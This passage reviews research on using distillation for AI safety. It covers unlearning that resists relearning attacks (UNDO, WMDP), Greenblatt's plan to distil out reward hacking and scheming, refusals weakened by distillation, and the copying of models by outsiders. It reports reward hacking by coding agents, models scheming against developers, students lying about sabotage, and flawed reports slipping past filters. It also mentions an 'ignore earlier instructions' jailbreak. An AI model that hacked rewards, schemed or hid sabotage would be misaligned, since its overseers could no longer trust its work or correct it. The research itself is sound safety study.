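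They then trained two students to match each oracle's probabilities. One was the original model, which already had the unwanted skill, and the other started from random weights. The KL divergence from the oracle fell close to zero for both. Next, the researchers acted as an attacker and trained all three models on the unwanted material for 500 steps, using about 8 million tokens of Korean or 2 million of arithmetic. They tried ten learning rates, which set the size of each change to the weights, and recorded the attacker's best result at each point.

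The original model quickly recovered its skill, while the fresh student learned about as slowly as the oracle. Since their outputs had been almost identical before the attack, the difference must have come from the weights. A developer who checked only outputs, even with a strict tolerance, could not have told which model retained the hidden skill.

A developer who had an oracle would simply use it, so the researchers next replaced it with models that had gone through ordinary unlearning. They tried three methods:

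- Gradient Difference trains the model to do worse on unwanted examples and well on wanted ones.
- Maximizing Entropy (MaxEnt) pushes the model towards giving every token the same probability on unwanted examples.
- Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) pushes the model's internal activations in a random direction on unwanted examples.

MaxEnt raised the loss on Korean from 3.47 to 12.38. Guessing evenly among the roughly 256,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary would give a loss of about 12.45, so the model predicted Korean barely better than chance. Its loss on English barely rose, from 4.94 to 4.99. In arithmetic, MaxEnt cut accuracy on multiplication and division from 87% to 1.3%, but it also cut accuracy on addition and subtraction from 88% to 80%.

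Fresh students relearned the skill more slowly than their suppressed teachers in all six combinations of method and task. Some students came close to a model trained only on filtered data. The weakest result was for RMU on arithmetic. That teacher scored only 62% on addition and subtraction and still solved 6.8% of the unwanted problems, so its student had worse outputs to learn from.

This method needs far fewer labels than filtering. For unlearning, the researchers had to label less than 0.01% of the training data as wanted or unwanted. For a model trained on 2 trillion tokens, 0.01% would be 200 million tokens. The distillation used unlabelled text, and they did not have to find all the Korean in it because the suppressed teacher output noise wherever Korean appeared.

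Even the oracle can learn Korean if someone trains it on enough Korean. This method can therefore protect a model no better than never having learned the skill would, which may not be much protection against an attacker with good training data and plenty of computation.

### UNDO

A fresh student is expensive. In these experiments, it took as many training steps as the original model. Lee and colleagues reduced the cost with a method called UNDO, short for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs:

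1. The developer applies an unlearning method to the original model.
2. The developer copies the suppressed model and damages the copy's weights.
3. The damaged copy trains to match the suppressed model's outputs until it has recovered most of the wanted skills.

The damage follows the formula

θ_damaged = (1 − α) θ_suppressed + αβN

θ is the weights, and N is random noise of the kind used to initialize a new network. The parameter α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the suppressed model to replace, and β sets the size of the noise. If α is 0, the suppressed model is unchanged, and if both are 1, the student starts from random weights.

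In the main comparison with other methods, α was 0.6 and β was 0.1. A weight of 0.50 with a noise value of 0.20 would become 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.20, or 0.212. At these settings, most of the damage comes from shrinking the weights and very little comes from the noise. The researchers found that α affected the results much more than β, and that shrinking the weights without adding noise could also work.

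To compare settings, they measured performance P on the unwanted skill after an attack and calculated

robustness = (P_UNDO − P_unlearned) / (P_filtered − P_unlearned)

P_unlearned is the score of a model that went through unlearning alone, and P_filtered is the score of one trained from scratch on filtered data. If retraining brought the unlearned model to 80% accuracy on multiplication, the filtered-data model to 20%, and the UNDO model to 32%, UNDO's robustness would be 0.8.

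More damage gave more robustness but took more computation to repair. For language, the relationship was roughly linear, and even an α of 0.2 helped noticeably. For arithmetic, the gain was meaningful only when α was at least 0.55. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of retraining on perfectly filtered data while using 60% to 80% as much computation.

UNDO saves computation by keeping part of the old network, but that part could include some of the hidden skill. In Stanton and colleagues' image classifiers, keeping 37.5% of the teacher's weights was enough to produce an almost exact copy. An UNDO student with α at 0.6 keeps 40% of the suppressed model's weights. The models and tasks were very different, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable. Still, a developer would have to test the robustness of each new model instead of relying on a value of α that worked elsewhere.

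At that setting, UNDO was more robust after both 40 and 500 attack steps than two earlier methods designed to resist relearning. Sharpness-Aware Minimization (SAM) trains a model so that small changes to its weights have little effect on its outputs. RepNoise adds noise to the model's internal activations for unwanted material. Both earlier methods deteriorated considerably under longer attacks.

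### Dangerous knowledge in a larger model

English and Korean are easy to separate, but useful and dangerous biology overlap. Lee and colleagues tried a more realistic case with Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google. They used the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, a set of questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge of biology and cyberattacks.

Unlearning was already difficult before any distillation. The harmful and harmless texts that come with WMDP differ in many ways besides their subject, and the researchers suspected that the unlearning methods were using these differences to tell the two sets apart. A model could then reach a low loss on the texts and still answer the benchmark's questions, so the researchers had another model turn both sets into questions and answers.

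UNDO slowed relearning of both biology and cyberattacks, but its models scored an average of 4.88% lower on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Other methods offered a similar balance between robustness and general ability, so UNDO no longer had the clear lead it had shown in the smaller experiments.

The researchers could use only mild damage because the model didn't recover from anything stronger:

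| α | MMLU score after distillation |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% |

Each MMLU question has four options, so a model that guessed would also score 25%. Lee and colleagues attribute the low score to too little training. With α at 0.6, their small models needed about 35% of the original training data to recover in language and 20% in arithmetic. They distilled Gemma on 300 million tokens, 0.015% of the 2 trillion it originally trained on. By the same proportions, it would have needed 400 to 700 billion. They expect AI companies to have enough data and computation to avoid the problem. This prediction is plausible, but more training would not help with knowledge that is both useful and dangerous.

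RepNoise was much weaker against an attacker who slightly shrank and perturbed the model's weights before retraining it. A developer who tests only ordinary retraining could therefore overestimate how well a method works.

Later work supports parts of these findings with other methods. *Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation* (2025) used distillation to remove visual knowledge from an image-and-text model. Retraining on 20% of the forgotten data raised accuracy on that data only from 29.3% to 30.6%, though retraining on larger shares restored more of the knowledge. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) found, like Lee and colleagues, that SAM was unreliable. The paper made unlearning on WMDP more robust by changing how the unlearning method alters a model's internal activations, without training a new student. If that approach holds up on larger models,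 it could be an alternative to UNDO that needs much less compute.

*DUET* (2026) distils a student from a teacher whose prompt tells it to refuse certain questions. In a test with 500 questions about Harry Potter, an instruction to ignore earlier instructions largely overcame the teacher's refusals but not the student's. This shows that the student's refusals did not depend on a removable prompt. The test provides little evidence about whether they would survive retraining, the attack that recovered hidden skills in Lee and colleagues' experiments.

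### Copying skills into a model believed harmless

Unlearning requires examples of what to remove. They are easy to collect for Korean, but a developer who suspects a model of having harmful aims may have no clear examples of them. In Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt proposed choosing examples of the skills to keep:

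1. The developer picks a weaker model that is very unlikely to have harmful aims, or starts from random weights.
2. The strong model carries out a large number of tasks that together show all the skills the developer needs.
3. The developer filters out examples that contain bad behaviour.
4. The weaker model trains to imitate the rest.

The student would usually be about as large as the teacher, since the purpose is to keep nearly all of the teacher's ability. In Greenblatt's central case, the teacher gained its skills through reinforcement learning, and the student is the base model the teacher was trained from. This works only if the base model doesn't already have the harmful aims. Lee and colleagues' retrained original shows the danger of starting with a model that does.

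Greenblatt's main example is reward hacking, which means getting a high reward without doing the task as intended. A coding agent might learn to pass tests by writing the expected answers into the program. If it did this throughout training, it might also learn to scheme, that is, to appear cooperative while working against its developers.

Filtering out hacks during the original training may be impossible. Many attempts combine a hack with useful work, so discarding them would lose the useful work too, and reinforcement learning would reward the agent for any hacks the filter missed. After training, the agent may already behave well on some tasks, or need only a little more training to do so, and the developer can take examples for distillation from those tasks. The filter then only has to catch the remaining hacks, and the agent is no longer learning to get past it.

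The other reason for hope is that copying skills learned by reinforcement learning takes far less computation than learning them did, as Thinking Machines Lab found in an experiment. A developer could therefore distil several times with different examples and compare the results. The comparison could also help explain the original model. For instance, if leaving out one kind of task made a bad habit disappear, the developer would know where the habit probably came from. It is less certain that distillation would take much less computation for skills from a model's initial training on text. Greenblatt doesn't know whether a developer could produce a base model as good as GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from 2025, with a fifth of the computation.

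He also hopes, more speculatively, that a student trained on a schemer's good behaviour might not become a single agent with a consistent plan. Many different hidden aims could produce the same examples, so the student might behave like a mixture of agents with those aims. Some of them would make clumsy plans that people could detect. Further training on examples from people or from a weaker, trustworthy model might then stop the student from imitating a schemer altogether. But the student might reproduce the teacher so precisely that it also follows the teacher's plan in rare situations, and any later reinforcement learning could bring the scheming back.

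### How the flaws could get through

Some flaws may be too subtle to filter. An agent that helps with safety research could leave out the one experiment that would have exposed a problem, and its report would still look competent. Greenblatt suggests a series of checks, from a low-compute AI review of everything to human judgement on selected cases.

A good filter would still miss many flaws in a large dataset. Suppose the strong model produces a million examples, 1% of them have a flaw, and the filter removes 95% of those. About 500 flawed examples would remain in a dataset of about 990,000. A person who read 300 examples from this dataset at random would have an 86% chance of seeing no flaws. Nobody knows how many flawed examples it would take to spoil a student, and those that remain are likely to be the hardest to recognise.

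Greenblatt suggests questioning the student about the examples during training. At first, the student is too weak to understand any sabotage in them. By the end, it may understand the sabotage well but lie about it. In between, there may be a period when it recognises a bad example and is still willing to say so. The developer could try to lengthen this period by leaving suspicious examples until late in training, training the student to be honest, and asking questions in a different format from the examples. The developer can remove the examples the student flags and distil again. If people can then see the sabotage for themselves, those examples are also good evidence against the teacher.

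The student might also inherit a flaw from the teacher that no example shows. The examples as a whole contain much information about the model that produced them, and training might recreate that model's internal structure in the student. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) describes a related effect called subliminal learning. In a 2025 experiment, students picked up a modified teacher's traits from training data unrelated to those traits. A filter that checks each example for bad behaviour would not detect the problem.

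This risk may be greater when the student starts close to the teacher's weights, and a base model is much closer than a random network to a teacher trained from it. Starting from random weights might therefore be safer, but it would lose most of the savings that make Greenblatt's central case attractive.

Finally, the misalignment might come from something other than the data. Perhaps training any sufficiently smart model to perform well tends to produce a schemer, because schemers are among the easiest well-performing models to find through training. In that case, better examples would not help, and Greenblatt thinks the problem may be basically hopeless. Overall, he considers distillation techniques "mildly to moderately promising". His post reports no experiments, but he cites work by Lee and colleagues as a similar idea developed independently.

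Greenblatt also suggests choosing training examples to control what the student knows, for instance to produce a capable model that knows very little about AI. But a capable student might work out the missing knowledge or infer it from how the teacher approaches other tasks. There is some evidence for this concern. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says, without giving figures, that in the company's own research, distilling from a frontier model could help a student gain dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the training exchanges contained little about those subjects. If the finding is right, removing openly dangerous examples is not enough to keep dangerous skills out of a student that learns general reasoning.

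### Whether refusals survive

Distillation can also leave behind things the developer wanted to keep, such as a model's refusals of harmful requests. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three small models that already had safety training. Each learned from a larger model in the same family, on about 15,000 harmless instructions. Some runs used training text in chat format, which includes the special markers that normally separate the user's messages from the model's replies, and others used plain text. All tests used chat format.

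The table shows the percentage of harmful requests each student complied with on two standard tests, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. The last column is for students trained on the dataset's own answers instead of a teacher's.

| Student and test | Before training | Distilled, plain text | Distilled, chat format | No teacher, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, HarmBench | 12.2 | 29.8 | 39.8 | 22.5 |
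| Llama 3B, SORRY-Bench | 26.7 | 27.4 | 30.9 | 28.7 |
| Gemma 2B, HarmBench | 11.6 | 14.3 | 19.6 | 13.3 |
| Gemma 2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 19.2 | 51.4 | 53.2 |
| Qwen 3B, HarmBench | 17.7 | 17.8 | 30.8 | 31.9 |
| Qwen 3B, SORRY-Bench | 36.3 | 34.9 | 41.0 | 41.7 |

Distillation in chat format weakened refusals in all six rows, even though the training data was harmless. But in three of them, training without a teacher did slightly more damage, so much of the loss seems to come from further training of any kind. Distillation was clearly worse than training without a teacher only for Llama and Gemma on HarmBench.

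Students trained on plain text kept more of their refusals but improved less at following instructions. Budathoki and colleagues conclude that the student's format matters more than the teacher's. Their figures suggest that whether the two formats match may matter more than either format alone. When the Llama student and its teacher used different formats, the student complied with 11% to 13% of HarmBench requests, about the same as before training. When both used plain text or both used chat format, it complied with 30% or 40%. The Gemma student also lost far more of its refusals when both models used chat format than when only one did.

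A medical model lost even more of its safety behaviour. *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025) trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on answers from Meditron-7B, a medical model, then used Llama Guard to judge replies to 50 harmful medical prompts. The student gave unsafe replies to 43, compared with 33 for the teacher and 23 for the student's original version. The paper treats the teacher as aligned despite its 33 unsafe replies. The student may have learned some of its permissiveness from the teacher, as well as losing some of its own caution.

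*DART* (2026) found a similar gap in models that learned to judge when a question about demographic groups calls for treating them differently. The student learned the teacher's reasoning but not the unstated constraints that kept the teacher's outputs safe, and the paper suggests that distillation may have this effect more generally. After the full procedure, which audits and repairs the student, the model was more accurate than the original (68.8% against 39.0%) and its outputs were less toxic.

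These results occur because ordinary training examples contain few harmful requests. Training therefore does little to preserve the student's refusals, and it changes weights on which they depend. Lee and colleagues' students failed to learn Korean for much the same reason, since nothing in the teacher's outputs required it.

If this explanation is right, a developer can preserve refusals by including harmful requests and suitable replies in the training examples. *SafeSteer* (2026) used a teacher that the researchers had pushed so strongly towards refusal that it turned down nearly all of 805 harmless instructions. Students trained from four starting models learned the safety behaviour without the excessive refusals. A teacher that would be useless in practice can still pass on a useful trait, provided the training transfers only that trait.

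*On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* (2026) proposes a way to repair models that no longer refuse harmful requests. The student starts as a copy of the damaged model and learns from two teachers. It learns to match the original, safe model on harmful requests and the damaged model on ordinary tasks, since the damaged model has the specialised skill the developer wants to keep. The code-review company could use this method if training on its own code made its assistant too willing to help with attacks. It would need to keep the original model and assemble harmful requests that cover the attacks it was worried about.

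### Distillation by outsiders

A company that sells access to a model can't control how its customers use the outputs. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It warned that models trained on such exchanges were unlikely to keep Claude's safeguards. By September, Anthropic had attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, and stated outright that the safeguards do not transfer. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* gives the same warning and adds that practice on harmless coding tasks may teach a student skills that are also useful for cyberattacks. These are the companies' own accounts, and both have a commercial interest in stopping competitors from copying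 their models. The claim about safeguards fits the experiments on refusals, but the developer of a copied model can add its own safety training. Some safeguards can't transfer because they are separate monitors that run alongside the original model.

Both companies report that they have made copying harder. OpenAI focuses on its models' private reasoning, which is especially valuable as training data. In its internal tests, automated attacks recovered this reasoning 54.0% of the time from GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time from GPT-6.2 Astra with newer ones. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) cites early evidence that new methods have cut the data distillers collect by around 90% to 99%. Even a 99% cut would leave about 1.5 million exchanges from a campaign as large as the one Anthropic attributed to Alibaba, nearly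 twice the 800,000 samples that DeepSeek used to train several of R1's students.
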